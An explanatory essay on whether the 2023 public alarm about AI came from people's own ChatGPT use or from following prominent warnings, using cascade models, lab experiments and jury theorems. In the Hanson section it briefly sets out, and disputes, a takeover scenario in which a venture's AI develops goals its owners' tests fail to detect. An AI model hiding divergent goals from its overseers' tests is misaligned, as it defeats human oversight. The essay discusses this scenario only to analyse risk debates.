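# Did people's own use of ChatGPT, or other people's warnings, drive the AI alarm of 2023?

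## Two explanations of the alarm over AI in 2023

Public concern about artificial intelligence (AI) rose sharply in 2023, in the months after the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers typed questions in fluent prose. Observers have offered two explanations. One is that people picked up the alarm from newspapers, open letters and well-known scientists. The other is that millions of people tried a chatbot and drew their own conclusions. Which explanation is right affects how much the concern is worth as evidence about AI. A million people's worry is informative if each of them saw something worrying, but if they worry because a few hundred prominent people told them to, it adds little to those few hundred opinions.

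The main events were these:

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT, free of charge.
- February 2023: Microsoft adds a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. On 16 February the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose describes a disturbing conversation with it.
- 14 March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4, a more capable model.
- 22 March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, publishes an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 1,100 people have signed by 29 March, when Kahn (2023) reports on it in Fortune.
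- May 2023: Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks on which chatbots rest, leaves Google and speaks publicly about the dangers.
- 30 May 2023: The Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, publishes a one-sentence statement that puts the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) counts more than 350 signatories, among them Hinton and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

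### The case that people followed others

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who studies how the press covers technology, gave the best-known version of this account in *2023: The Year of AI Panic*, which the blog Techdirt published that December. She says journalists at first wrote about copyright in AI-generated images and students who cheated with ChatGPT, and that Roose's column was the turning point. Microsoft's chief technology officer called the column one of the most-read stories in the newspaper's history. From then on, Weiss-Blatt writes, editors competed for the most outlandish headline, until *Time* printed "The End of Humanity" on its cover in June. The two open letters brought further coverage, and some of the people behind the warnings later addressed legislators in Washington and London.

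She points to the money behind the letters. By her figures, Elon Musk supplied nearly 90% of the Future of Life Institute's funds, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker from the effective altruism movement (which tries to direct charity by evidence and calculation), supplied over 90% of the Center for AI Safety's. She puts the effective altruism movement's total spending on existential risk from AI since 2014 at half a billion dollars. In her 2024 sequel for Techdirt, she called the result a top-down movement rather than a grassroots one.

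This evidence shows that warnings multiplied and who paid some of the people issuing them. It doesn't show how many readers believed the warnings, and Weiss-Blatt offers no poll of the public. In a later Freethink essay, *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she cites a Guardian journalist who said that his piece on AI's worst cases had drawn five times as many readers as its counterpart on the best cases. But people could also have chosen the gloomier piece because they were already uneasy. If editors then printed more of what drew readers, readers influenced newspapers as well.

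Jascha Bareis's *Ask Me Anything* examines company websites, the writings and interviews of Silicon Valley figures, and New York Times articles, and concludes that privileged promoters and a media frenzy drove the hype around chatbots. Bareis adds that the public both felt this dynamic and helped sustain it, which is a weaker claim than Weiss-Blatt's. Samuel and colleagues analysed nearly 70,000 headlines (Rutgers Bloustein School, 2025) and argue that fearful wording feeds negative views of AI. They rely on earlier literature about the power of such headlines to link the wording to people's views.

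Herding means coming to the same view or action as others by following them, and it covers several mechanisms. The strictest is the informational cascade, in which people copy those who acted earlier, regardless of their own information. Weiss-Blatt's account more closely resembles an availability cascade, in which a belief spreads because repetition makes it seem more plausible and because doubting it hurts a person's social standing. She documents the repetition at length but offers much less evidence that doubters suffered socially, and many academics and columnists, including her, expressed doubts publicly in 2023.

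Herding also does not imply that the feared thing is harmless. In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) grant that algorithmic systems can pose real threats and that many critics raised concerns level-headedly. They object to fear appeals that crowd out such criticism.

### The case that people judged for themselves

The rival explanation is that people's own use of ChatGPT drove the alarm. OpenAI (2022) invited anyone to try it for free, with little publicity. Willison (2023) quotes a report that many employees did not notice the launch, and that the highest guess in a staff betting pool was 100,000 users in the first week. OpenAI's president announced a million within five days. In its own post, OpenAI warned that the program sometimes wrote plausible-sounding nonsense, could fail a question and then answer it correctly after a slight rewording, and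 talked too much. Users who were impressed therefore did not get that impression from advertising.

Before ChatGPT, most people knew AI through other people's descriptions. With it, a teacher could set her own essay question and a programmer could submit his own broken code, and each could judge the answer well. Economists call what each learned a private signal, meaning information that one person has and others cannot see directly. A public signal is information that everyone can see at once, such as GPT-4's published exam scores or an open letter. In its strongest form, the first-hand explanation holds that a great many private signals arrived within a few months, and that many of them led people to the same conclusion because ChatGPT did things they had thought were years off. Someone who saw this could revise her view of how fast AI was moving without trusting any expert. And since people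 tried different things, their errors need not all have been in the same direction, though how far this holds depends on how much their chats differed.

The timing gives this account some support. Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes a study of 69,890 headlines from 2018 to 2024, which found that moral language about AI rose most sharply within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, months before the first open letter. This is evidence against the letters as the origin of the alarm, but not against the press, since journalists write headlines. Critics of the extinction statement also accepted that AI had changed. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) answered no, but agreed that 2023 had brought a leap in capabilities that might have raised the chance of catastrophe.

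Widespread use of ChatGPT explains the alarm only if it left people worried, and a chat can reassure as well as alarm. A user who caught ChatGPT inventing facts had a private signal too, and one who got a good cover letter out of it may simply have been pleased. *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (2023) found mostly positive sentiment in tweets about the new tools, especially in tweets that described using ChatGPT. Illustrators were an exception, chiefly because companies had trained image generators on their work without consent. These findings come from Twitter users, who are a poor sample of the public.

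### Hanson's objection to the inference

The economist Robin Hanson published *AI risk, again* (2023) on 3 March, eleven days before GPT-4 and nearly three weeks before the pause letter. He opened it by remarking that language models had "spooked a great many". His evidence was his own Twitter feed, which included an unusual number of people who had worried about AI for years. He was interested in whether their alarm was justified.

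Hanson argues that large organisations already outstrip any individual, and that competition keeps the cost of controlling them tolerable. He expects the same of AI ventures, even if that cost doubled or quadrupled. In his view, the feared catastrophe would require a break from this pattern. One small venture would have to find a single innovation, keep it from every rival, and quickly grow from almost nothing to more power than the rest of the world combined. Its system would have to be an agent with its own goals, and its owners' tests would have to miss that those goals had diverged from theirs. Hanson grants that this is logically possible, but says the new chatbots were especially unlike such a system, which made early 2023 an odd time to complain that one of them might have killed everybody. Some readers replied that a program trained to predict the next word might reach human performance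 with enough data. In a note of 7 March, he answered that a sudden explosion of this kind would also take high competence in designing and testing new AI architectures.

So Hanson can accept that people reacted to the technology itself and still think they reacted badly. The likelihood ratio of an observation is how many times more probable it is if a claim is true than if the claim is false. In effect, Hanson holds that a fluent chatbot was about as probable whether or not an explosion was coming, so the ratio was near one, and using ChatGPT for an evening should not have changed anyone's estimate of extinction risk much. The argument is good for extinction, but weaker for the claim that software would soon take over much office work, because a good answer to a work question seems to be stronger evidence for that claim.

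On automation he relies on history. He writes that bursts of anxiety have come roughly every three decades since the 1930s, each after impressive demonstrations of something new, and that those who feared machines would soon take all human labour were wrong each time. A handful of false alarms is weak grounds for dismissing the next one. If his history is right, though, it also counts against Weiss-Blatt's account, because the earlier scares did not need effective altruist money to start.

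### Evidence and arguments at second hand

The contrast between own use and following others leaves out a large category in between, second-hand evidence, meaning facts about what a chatbot did that reach a person through others, such as screenshots, demonstrations or test results. Roose's column provided such evidence. He had used the Bing chatbot himself and his readers had not, but the newspaper printed parts of the conversation, so they could judge for themselves what the program had written. The front-page headline, with its "Creeped Me Out", conveyed Roose's alarm instead. Weiss-Blatt treats the column as the moment the panic began, but it also showed a very large readership a sample of the chatbot's output, though one chosen for its strangeness.

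Arguments belong in this middle ground too. A person who reads a case for danger, checks the steps and accepts it has used her own judgement, even if she has never opened ChatGPT. Of the two open letters, the pause letter included reasons, some as rhetorical questions, while the extinction statement was a single sentence that drew almost all its force from the names of its signatories.

Deferring to prominent people can also be sensible, provided they know something the follower does not and have not merely copied one another. One reader complained below Hanson's essay that critics of the doom arguments never took them on directly, which left him little to weigh but other people's opinions. The reader said that Hanson was smart and not worried, which made the reader himself somewhat less worried, but that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent author of such arguments, was also smart and very worried.

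Each of the three routes would have produced a different pattern of concern. If other people's alarm drove it, concern should have risen after prominent warnings, and about as much among people who had never used a chatbot as among users. If first-hand use drove it, concern should have risen earliest and most among users, and should have depended on what happened in their chats. Second-hand evidence could have worried users and non-users alike, at almost any point after November 2022, so concern among non-users does not prove herding.

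### Hearing of ChatGPT, using it and worrying about it

Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025), in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, surveyed the same Dutch adults repeatedly through 2023 and measured separately whether they had heard of ChatGPT, had used it and were concerned. Commentary on the polls often conflates the three. Respondents could answer that they had never heard of ChatGPT, had heard of it but not tried it, had tried it once or a few times, or used it regularly. Only those who had heard of it were then asked whether it would make society worse or better, on a scale from 1 to 7.

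Awareness of ChatGPT rose from 56% in January and February to 88% in September and October, and news coverage played a part. Among people who had not yet heard of ChatGPT, the researchers estimated that 45% of light readers of ChatGPT coverage and 54% of heavy readers would learn of it by the next survey round. But they did not detect any effect of the coverage's tone on people's views of ChatGPT's impact. The average rating of its impact on society was 3.6, slightly to the negative side of the midpoint. It dipped to 3.3 in March and April, when GPT-4 and the pause letter came out, and had returned to 3.6 by the autumn. The dip is at most suggestive, because the group answering the question kept gaining people who had only just heard of ChatGPT.

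This counts against the herding account but does not refute it. Dubèl and colleagues found no panic in the Dutch press or public, so, as they point out, they could not test whether the media drive one. They also estimated exposure from the outlets people usually read, without knowing which articles those people saw. Swiss data give the herding account some support. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compared surveys from 2022 and 2023, found that acceptance of AI had fallen, and named media coverage as a likely major cause. But coverage and use both grew between the two surveys, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

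"Concern" about AI covers several worries. In August 2023, more than half of Americans told the Pew Research Center that they were "more concerned than excited", a result cited in *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, but the question was about the growing use of AI and did not mention extinction. According to *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), most people worry more about concrete problems such as losing their jobs than about existential risk. Much of the press also focused on concrete problems. For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), two people classified 400 news sentences about danger, half from before ChatGPT's launch and half from after. The share that presented AI as the source of the danger rose from 35% to 64% by one reader's count and from 31% to 67.5% by the other's, and the growth seemed to come from specific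 abuses such as fraud. Weiss-Blatt notes that even among those who signed the pause letter, many did not believe in an existential risk and wanted to draw attention to other dangers.

Each worry may therefore have developed differently. A translator who watched ChatGPT produce a decent page learned something about her trade, but almost nothing about whether some later system might escape its makers' control. She had to rely on arguments or other people's judgement to assess that risk.

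## How an informational cascade works and what breaks it

Two 1992 papers show how people can have good reasons to defer to one another and still learn almost nothing as a group. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) introduced the model that gave the informational cascade its name in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. Banerjee (1992) independently developed a similar model in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*. In both models, each person weighs the evidence correctly and cares only about making the right choice, so people don't defer out of panic or a wish to fit in.

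### A worked example

In the model, people take turns choosing between two actions, in an order everyone knows. Each person has one private signal and sees what everyone before them chose, but can't see or ask about those people's signals.

Suppose people are deciding whether to sign a public warning that AI is a serious danger. At the start, the danger is as likely to be real as not. Each person's signal is right 70% of the time, so 70% of people get a worrying signal if the danger is real, and 70% get a reassuring one if it isn't.

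Ruth decides first. She has only her own signal, so she signs if it is worrying and declines if it is reassuring, and her choice reveals her signal. Suppose she signs. Owen decides next. If his signal is worrying, he signs too. If it is reassuring, it exactly cancels Ruth's and leaves him at even odds, so he tosses a coin. Suppose he signs as well.

Inga now sees two signatures. If the danger is real, Ruth signs with probability 0.7. Owen signs with probability 0.85, which is 0.7 for a worrying signal plus half of the remaining 0.3 for the coin. Both sign with probability 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595. If the danger is not real, Ruth signs with probability 0.3 and Owen with probability 0.65, so both sign with probability 0.195. Two signatures are about 3.05 times as probable if the danger is real. Inga started at even odds, so her odds that the danger is real are now about 3 to 1.

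If her own signal is reassuring, it multiplies the odds by 0.3/0.7 and brings them down to 1.3 to 1, or a 57% chance that the danger is real, so she still signs. With a worrying signal, she would put the chance at 88% and sign too. Her decision no longer depends on her signal, so a cascade has begun.

Paul, who comes after Inga, knows that she would have signed in either case, so he learns nothing from her signature and faces the same 3 to 1 as she did. He signs whatever his own signal is, and so does everyone after him.

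Cascades start fast and often go wrong. When each person's signal is right 70% of the time, the chance that a cascade has begun is 79% after two people and over 99% after six. About a quarter of the cascades in this example settle on the wrong act, so a queue of a million people ends up right about 75% of the time, compared with 70% for Ruth alone. Eleven people who compared their signals and went with the majority would be right 92% of the time.

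Banerjee illustrates the waste with two restaurants. People think restaurant A is slightly more likely to be the better one, at 51% to 49%. Of 100 diners, 99 have private signals in favour of B, but the one whose signal favours A chooses first. The second diner's signal cancels out the first's, so she falls back on the slight initial preference for A, and all 100 end up eating there. If she had followed her own signal, the third diner would have chosen B, and so would the rest. Banerjee calls the harm each follower does to those behind her a herd externality. He shows that a group may do better if someone keeps the first few people from seeing each other's choices.

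### Why a long cascade is easy to break

The odds in the example stay at 3.05 to 1 no matter how many more people sign, because only Ruth's and Owen's choices contained any information. A contrary signal outweighs those odds if it is right more than about 75% of the time, so anyone who has one will leave the cascade, however long it has run.

Suppose Vera has used a chatbot for weeks and her signal is right 80% of the time. If her signal is reassuring, it cuts the odds from 3.05 to 1 down to 0.76 to 1, and she declines to sign. If the people behind her know how accurate her signal is, they start from those odds too. An ordinary 70% signal is then enough to decide whether someone signs, so people go back to using their own signals. If a second user like Vera also declines, the odds drop to 0.19 to 1 and the cascade reverses, so that even people with worrying signals stop signing.

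But the others have to know that Vera is well informed. Bikhchandani and colleagues assume that if someone departs from a cascade for no apparent reason, the people after her act as though she had made the expected choice. An anonymous sceptic on Twitter might therefore have had no effect, while a programmer who posted her test results might have had a large one.

News that everyone sees can also break a cascade, even if it is less reliable than one person's private signal. In the example, a public signal that is right only 57% of the time would be enough to make people's own signals affect their choices again. Repeated news makes the correct cascade more likely. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that 1,000 people whose private signals are right 75% of the time have an 81% chance of ending in the correct cascade without public news. An average of one public signal per thousand people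 raises that chance to 86%, and ten raise it to 98%.

Whether ChatGPT gave its users a signal that was right more than 75% of the time depends on the question. An hour's use probably gives a signal that good about whether a chatbot can draft a passable business letter. If Hanson is right that the likelihood ratio is near one for extinction, the signal on that question is right only about half the time. First-hand use could therefore have broken a cascade about office work without breaking one about extinction.

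A cascade can also keep people calm. Before November 2022, many people may have been unworried about AI partly because nobody around them seemed worried. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that something similar happened with hybrid corn in Iowa between 1928 and 1941. Farmers waited an average of nine years after first hearing of it to plant it, then adopted it widely, probably because new information about its yields had reached them. If ChatGPT's release broke a similar cascade, the model would predict a sudden swing in opinion, and the new opinion would rest on more evidence than the old.

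Well-informed people who speak early can instead start a cascade. If the first person in the queue has a signal that is right 80% of the time and everyone else's is right 70% of the time, the second person does best to copy her whatever his own signal, and the entire cascade rests on one opinion. Bikhchandani and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants to change a community's behaviour should start by persuading its leaders. If opinion spreads this way, a campaign like the one Weiss-Blatt describes, with letters signed by famous people, would be good strategy. But the signatures would contain much less information if most of the signatories had followed Hinton.

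### When the crowd and one's own signal agree

Suppose Paul signs, and his own signal was worrying. He would have signed if he had been alone, and he would also have signed to follow the others. Onlookers see only a long list of signatures, so they can't tell which he did. If the danger is real, 70% of the people in the cascade are in Paul's position, and 30% are even if it isn't.

Economists call this an identification problem, and a bigger sample doesn't solve it. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey of the three decades of work since the 1992 papers, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) warn against equating a cascade with a run of identical acts. People would also end up acting alike, and be right, if everybody could see everybody else's signals. Near-unanimous worry about AI would therefore be compatible with either blind copying or excellent information.

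An informational cascade differs from other herd behavior in that people would have made the same choice even if their private signal had been the opposite. Experimenters can test for this in a laboratory. In *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, Kariv (2004) had participants state their beliefs as well as choose, which shows whether their own signals still influenced them. Outside the laboratory, the useful evidence comes from people whose experience went against the crowd, such as users who found ChatGPT boring or disappointing in the spring of 2023. If these users were as worried as everyone else, their worry came from something other than their chats, but if they were calmer, their own experience still affected how worried they were.

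People in the model see every refusal, whereas a published open letter lists only those who agreed to sign. A thousand signatures are stronger evidence of agreement if the organisers approached twelve hundred people than if they approached fifty thousand, and a newspaper reader in March 2023 had no way to know how many people had been approached.

### Talking, and answering in private

For real examples of cascades, Bikhchandani and colleagues preferred cases in which people act in sequence, watch what others do instead of discussing it, and face no penalty for acting differently. The alarm of 2023 involved a lot of discussion, as people posted screenshots, argued over them and gave their reasons.

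Even a little more detail than yes or no makes a large difference. Inga will sign if she puts the chance of danger at 57%, and also if she puts it at 88%. If she states the number, Paul can infer her signal from it, and the cascade never starts. Bikhchandani and colleagues noted in 1992 that when people can choose from a continuous range of acts, behaviour generally converges on the correct one. Concern about AI comes in degrees, and many of the people who discussed extinction in 2023 did so in percentages. A cascade could most easily have formed around petitions and headlines, because they reduce degrees of concern to a plain yes.

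*Taking the Road Less Traveled* (Cao and Hirshleifer, 2002) models what happens when people can tell each other how their choices turned out, or what their private signals were. Cascades then need not last forever, and some break up without any outside shock, but wrong ones still form and may persist.

One cause is that people learn nothing about an option that nobody tries. In Cao and Hirshleifer's simplest case, one project always pays 1, and another pays either 0 or 2 but averages slightly less than 1. The first person gets a discouraging signal about the uncertain project and takes the safe one. The second gets an encouraging signal, but it only cancels out the discouraging one she infers from the first person's choice. The safe project still looks slightly better, so she takes it too, as does everyone after her. Sharing their results doesn't help, because all of those results concern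 the safe project. If the first person had tried the uncertain project, everyone would have learned its value.

Someone who kept away from ChatGPT because her colleagues distrusted it was in this position, and she could easily get out of it by trying the product, which was free and took a minute. Extinction is a harder case because there are no past outcomes to talk about, so conversation can pass on only signals and arguments. Cao and Hirshleifer also find that passing on signals fails in the long run if it takes any effort. When each person can learn everything her predecessor knows with a little effort, somebody eventually decides she knows enough and doesn't bother, and the people after her lose what earlier people knew.

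Polls also differ from petitions in that other people don't see the answers. This removes one motive for going along with the crowd, the wish to look right-minded, though a respondent may still want to please an interviewer. It doesn't remove the informational motive. A woman who became worried because every scientist on television seemed worried will sincerely tell a pollster that she is worried, so even anonymous concern can be entirely second-hand. A poll with a graded scale still reveals more than a petition, because two people who would both sign may answer "somewhat" and "very" concerned, and the difference may reflect their private signals.

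### Availability cascades

The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a messier process in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall examples, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic, and each repetition of a fear makes examples easier to recall. Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, beside a buried chemical dump. In their account, press coverage, campaigning residents and politicians reinforced one another's alarm in the late 1970s until the public was more afraid than the evidence of harm justified.

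Two motives drive the process. The informational motive resembles Inga's, since people who know little about a risk take other people's words as evidence. The reputational motive is that people want others' approval. The two reinforce each other, because listeners who can't tell that someone is speaking only to please will take those words as evidence. Kuran and Sunstein also describe activists who set out to start such cascades, whom they call availability entrepreneurs, and acknowledge that these campaigns sometimes do good by drawing attention to a real danger.

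Inga and Paul, like the people in the 1992 model, know that a copied signature adds nothing, so their odds stay at 3 to 1. Someone who takes each signature for an independent judgement multiplies her odds by 2.33 each time. After ten signatures they are about 4,800 to 1, and an evening of using a chatbot will not change her mind. Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Imitation*, cite experiments in which people do neglect such overlap between sources. In one of them, by Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker, participants moved four at a time and would have done better to ignore their predecessors altogether.

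Social penalties also make conformity last. Bikhchandani and colleagues observe that where people fear sanctions, a consensus grows firmer as more people join it, while a purely informational cascade stays as fragile as when it began. If the AI alarm of 2023 was mainly informational, modest news should have been able to reverse it, and people should have told pollsters roughly what they said in public. If it was mainly reputational, driven by fear of sanctions, it should have hardened with time, and people should have sounded more worried in public than in private.

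### What people do in the laboratory

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt turned the model into a game in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). One urn held two light balls and one dark, the other held two dark and one light, and the experimenters chose one of the urns at random. Six players took turns privately seeing a ball drawn from the chosen urn, then announcing a guess about which urn it was. The ball pointed to the correct urn two-thirds of the time, and a correct guess earned money. In most rounds where the early guesses made it rational for later players to ignore their own ball, they did so and a cascade formed. Hung and Plott replicated the experiment in *Information Cascades* (2001), added a version that rewarded players for agreeing with each other, and observed substantial cascades.

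Others doubted that the players had reasoned as the theory requires. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, found that the simple rule of following one's own signal explained the choices in their experiment much better than correct updating did. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 experiments. To maximise her winnings, a player should have gone against her own signal whenever it was more likely wrong than right, but the average player did so only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1. An earlier version of the paper reported that in situations where players should have followed others, they earned 53% of what they could have.

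Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment on *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, thought this too harsh. Weizsäcker had estimated the accuracy of the signals from the data, although the players knew the true figures. Using those figures and 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues found the same bias, but smaller. Players chose well 60% of the time when they should have followed others, against Weizsäcker's 44%, and 92% of the time when they should have trusted their own signal. The average player switched at odds of about 1.6 to 1. This estimate is better than Weizsäcker's because it uses what the players actually knew.

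This stubbornness changes the worked example. If Owen favours his own signal, he declines to sign when the evidence is tied, instead of tossing a coin. His signature would therefore mean that his signal was worrying, and the two signatures together would give odds of 5.4 to 1 that the worry is justified. Inga's reassuring signal lowers those odds to 2.3 to 1, which is still enough for the average player to go against their own signal. A cascade can still begin with her, but it rests on better evidence, and Vera would now need a signal that is right more than about 84% of the time to leave it.

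Agranov and colleagues report a finding by De Filippis and others that people overweight their own signal only when it conflicts with what others are doing. If that carries over to chatbots, a user who found ChatGPT reassuring while everyone else was worried would have given that experience too much weight, but a user who found it alarming would not have.

The urn experiments compare a person's own signal with other people's choices, which are less clear evidence. A fairer test keeps the information the same and varies only whether it comes from a person's own experience or someone else's. *The tree of experience in the forest of information* (Simonsohn, Karlsson and colleagues, 2008) reports such a test with 72 students in Sweden. They played in sessions of twelve, divided into groups of four, and each student picked a number from 1 to 7 in each of ten rounds. Payment depended on the student's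 own number and the lowest number in the group, so students benefited from predicting how low the others would go. After each round, everyone saw all twelve choices, and the computer shuffled the groups at random. Choices from other groups were therefore just as useful for predicting the next round as choices from a student's own group. The students nonetheless gave their own group's choices about twice as much weight. Simonsohn and colleagues estimate that a student who weighted all the choices equally would have earned about 82 Swedish crowns instead of 73.

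In two further experiments, people played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, though both do better if neither does than if both do. Only the behaviour of a player's last partner detectably affected her next move. Players gave little weight to the behaviour of the other pairs, even though they recalled it accurately in one experiment and wrote it down after each round in the other.

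More recent work supports this. In *Not Learning from Others*, Conlon, Mani and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments in which two people gathered relevant facts separately and could share them. Participants responded substantially less to facts the other person had found than to equally relevant facts they had found themselves. This held even when the experimenter passed the information on perfectly, or when participants watched the other person discover it.

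These results somewhat favour the first-hand explanation. Someone who had used ChatGPT probably gave her own chats more weight than a columnist's, whether or not they deserved it. But experience can also mislead people about rare events. Simonsohn and colleagues review studies in which people who read a description of a gamble acted as if they overrated its rare outcomes, while people who learned by repeated trial underrated them. They add that the two groups did not have the same information. A reader of Roose's column may have overrated how often a chatbot turns sinister, and a user after fifty uneventful sessions may have underrated it. First-hand use could therefore make people calmer about rare disasters than the evidence warrants.

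But the laboratory players all had a signal, and many people in 2023 had never used a chatbot. Banerjee's model includes people with no signal of their own, who copy whoever went before them. A preference for one's own experience can't keep these people from copying, because they have no experience to rely on.

Copying others can also improve people's guesses. Agranov and colleagues had groups of eight guess the colour of an urn over twenty rounds, with signals that were right 60% of the time. Some groups saw everyone's signals, while others also saw everyone's past guesses. The guesses contained no new information, but the people who saw them did better. They relied on others mostly when the signals were almost evenly split and the right answer was hard to work out, so they benefited from other people's calculations. People who saw each other's guesses but not each other's signals also did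 better than those who worked alone, though groups of eight did no better than groups of four.

### Where the two explanations differ

Theory and laboratory experiments suggest five comparisons. These work best when a warning conveys alarm without new facts, as the extinction statement did, because any new facts in it would be second-hand evidence.

| Comparison | If own use drove the alarm | If other people's alarm drove it |
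|---|---|---|
| Timing | Concern rises as use spreads, including in weeks without prominent warnings | Concern jumps after prominent warnings, whether or not use is growing |
| Users and non-users | Users worry more than non-users who held similar views beforehand, and how much depends on what happened in their chats | Users and non-users who saw the same warnings worry about equally, whatever happened in the chats |
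| Assigned use | People whom researchers pick at random to use a chatbot change their level of concern | Use alone changes little |
| Assigned warnings | A warning without new facts changes little, least of all among experienced users | Such a warning raises concern, and more so with respected names attached |
| Reasons people give | Things the chatbot did for them or in front of them | Experts, headlines and the worry of people they know |

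## Whether millions of chats are independent evidence

Suppose the first-hand explanation is right, and everyone who worried about AI in 2023 did so because of their own chats. How much their concern should sway someone who has never used a chatbot depends on whether the users' evidence was independent and on how much a chat could reveal about the danger. Even a million independent chats would be poor evidence of catastrophe if chats had no bearing on it. If chats did have a bearing on it but a million users all made nearly the same observation, their evidence would be worth little more than one user's.

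### Common causes

Two people's judgments can be statistically dependent even if neither person influences the other, which is all that independence means in everyday speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls it a tempting mistake to assume that votes are statistically independent whenever voters don't affect each other. Two teachers on different continents may each ask ChatGPT for an essay and never hear of each other. If the first is impressed, the second probably will be too, because the same program wrote both essays.

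Agreement of this kind isn't always a problem, since two honest witnesses agree because both saw what happened. The test is whether the signals are conditionally independent given the truth, which means that for someone who already knows the truth, one signal doesn't help predict another. The French mathematician Condorcet proved in 1785 that if every voter is right more than half the time, and the votes are independent given the truth, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. This is why eleven people with 70% signals could reach 92% in the earlier example.

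Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, explain why real groups rarely meet this condition. It holds if people don't influence one another and the truth is the only common cause of their opinions, but opinions usually have other common causes. In one of their examples, sunny weather makes every juror think better of the defendant. One juror's vote is then a clue to the weather, and so to how another juror voted, even for someone who already knows that the defendant is innocent. The votes are independent again once the weather and every other common cause are known. But in some circumstances most people will be wrong, as when a team of doctors relies on a pregnancy test that has given a false negative. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's jury theorem for such cases, the majority of a very large group is right only as often as circumstances favour the right answer.

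Early users' impressions of ChatGPT had an obvious common cause in the program itself. It had the same strengths and gaps for all of them, and the same fluent, confident style unless they asked for another. Each user produced fresh evidence, unlike jurors who look at the same exhibits, but this doesn't make the evidence independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of doctors who each run their own virus test on one patient, when something in the patient's body may spoil every test.

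Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, describe a jury in which the truth affects the shared evidence and the evidence affects the votes. A bigger jury cancels out individual jurors' misreadings of the evidence, but it can't correct evidence that is itself misleading, such as an innocent person's hair that the wind has blown to the crime scene.

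To apply the model to ChatGPT, suppose the program's performance has an 80% chance of correctly indicating whether very capable AI is near, and each user interprets that performance correctly 70% of the time. A single user is then right 62% of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3). A majority of a million users would almost never misinterpret the performance, so it would be right 80% of the time. Adding another hundred million users would not raise that figure.

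The problem is much smaller if the question is what ChatGPT itself could do. The chats are informative about its abilities because those abilities influenced every one of them. A million varied chats are excellent evidence that it could write a decent cover letter and that it sometimes invented references. They are much weaker evidence about later systems, because they all describe one program.

### The effective number of observations

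Statisticians can put a number on this loss. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of overlapping sources carries as much information as some smaller number of independent ones. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, give their formula for this effective number of observations:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

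Here n is the number of people and r is the average correlation between their errors. If one person's error doesn't help predict another's, r is 0 and the crowd counts as n independent people. If everyone makes the same error, r is 1 and the crowd counts as one person.

The formula is derived from how much an average of many estimates varies around the truth. When errors are independent, averaging n estimates divides the variance, a standard measure of spread, by n. When they are correlated, averaging reduces the variance less, to (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times that of a single estimate. The effective number is the number of independent estimates whose average would be equally precise. Because r measures the correlation between errors, two users who agree because both are right do not raise it.

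| Users | Worth if r = 0.01 | Worth if r = 0.05 | Worth if r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 50.3 | 16.8 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 91.0 | 19.6 | 5.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 100.0 | 20.0 | 5.0 |

Two users would hardly notice a correlation of 0.05 between them, but it reduces a million users to about 20 independent observations. The first thousand users provide 19.6 of these, and the other 999,000 add less than half an observation. With a correlation of r between users, no number of users can provide more than 1/r independent observations.

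The calculation assumes that r stays the same as the crowd grows. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proves that very large groups can find the right answer despite significant correlation if the average covariance between members becomes small as the group grows. This could happen if people shared errors only with their neighbours, because most pairs in a big country aren't neighbours. But all ChatGPT users had used the same program, so they could share errors however far apart they lived.

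### What raises or lowers the correlation

The 0.05 is only an illustration, and the true figure for ChatGPT users in 2023 is unknown. Broomell and Budescu model what it would depend on. Each judge forms an opinion by weighing several pieces of information, and judges agree more closely when those pieces overlap and when they give them similar weights. In one study they describe, thirteen managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine forecast its annual page sales from the same five facts, and their forecasts correlated at 0.60 on average. They also cite correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 among medical experts. These figures compare the judgments themselves, so they include agreement between people who were right. The r in the formula would therefore probably be lower.

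ChatGPT users chose their own tasks, which should reduce r further. A programmer with broken code and a translator with an awkward idiom tested different abilities, and ChatGPT could succeed at one task and fail at the other. Their expertise also helps, because each could catch mistakes the other would have missed. Users who asked about subjects they didn't know judged mostly by how well the answer read, and since it read well for nearly everyone, their judgments tended to agree. Careless judgment also lowers r, but it doesn't improve the evidence, because it makes each observation less reliable.

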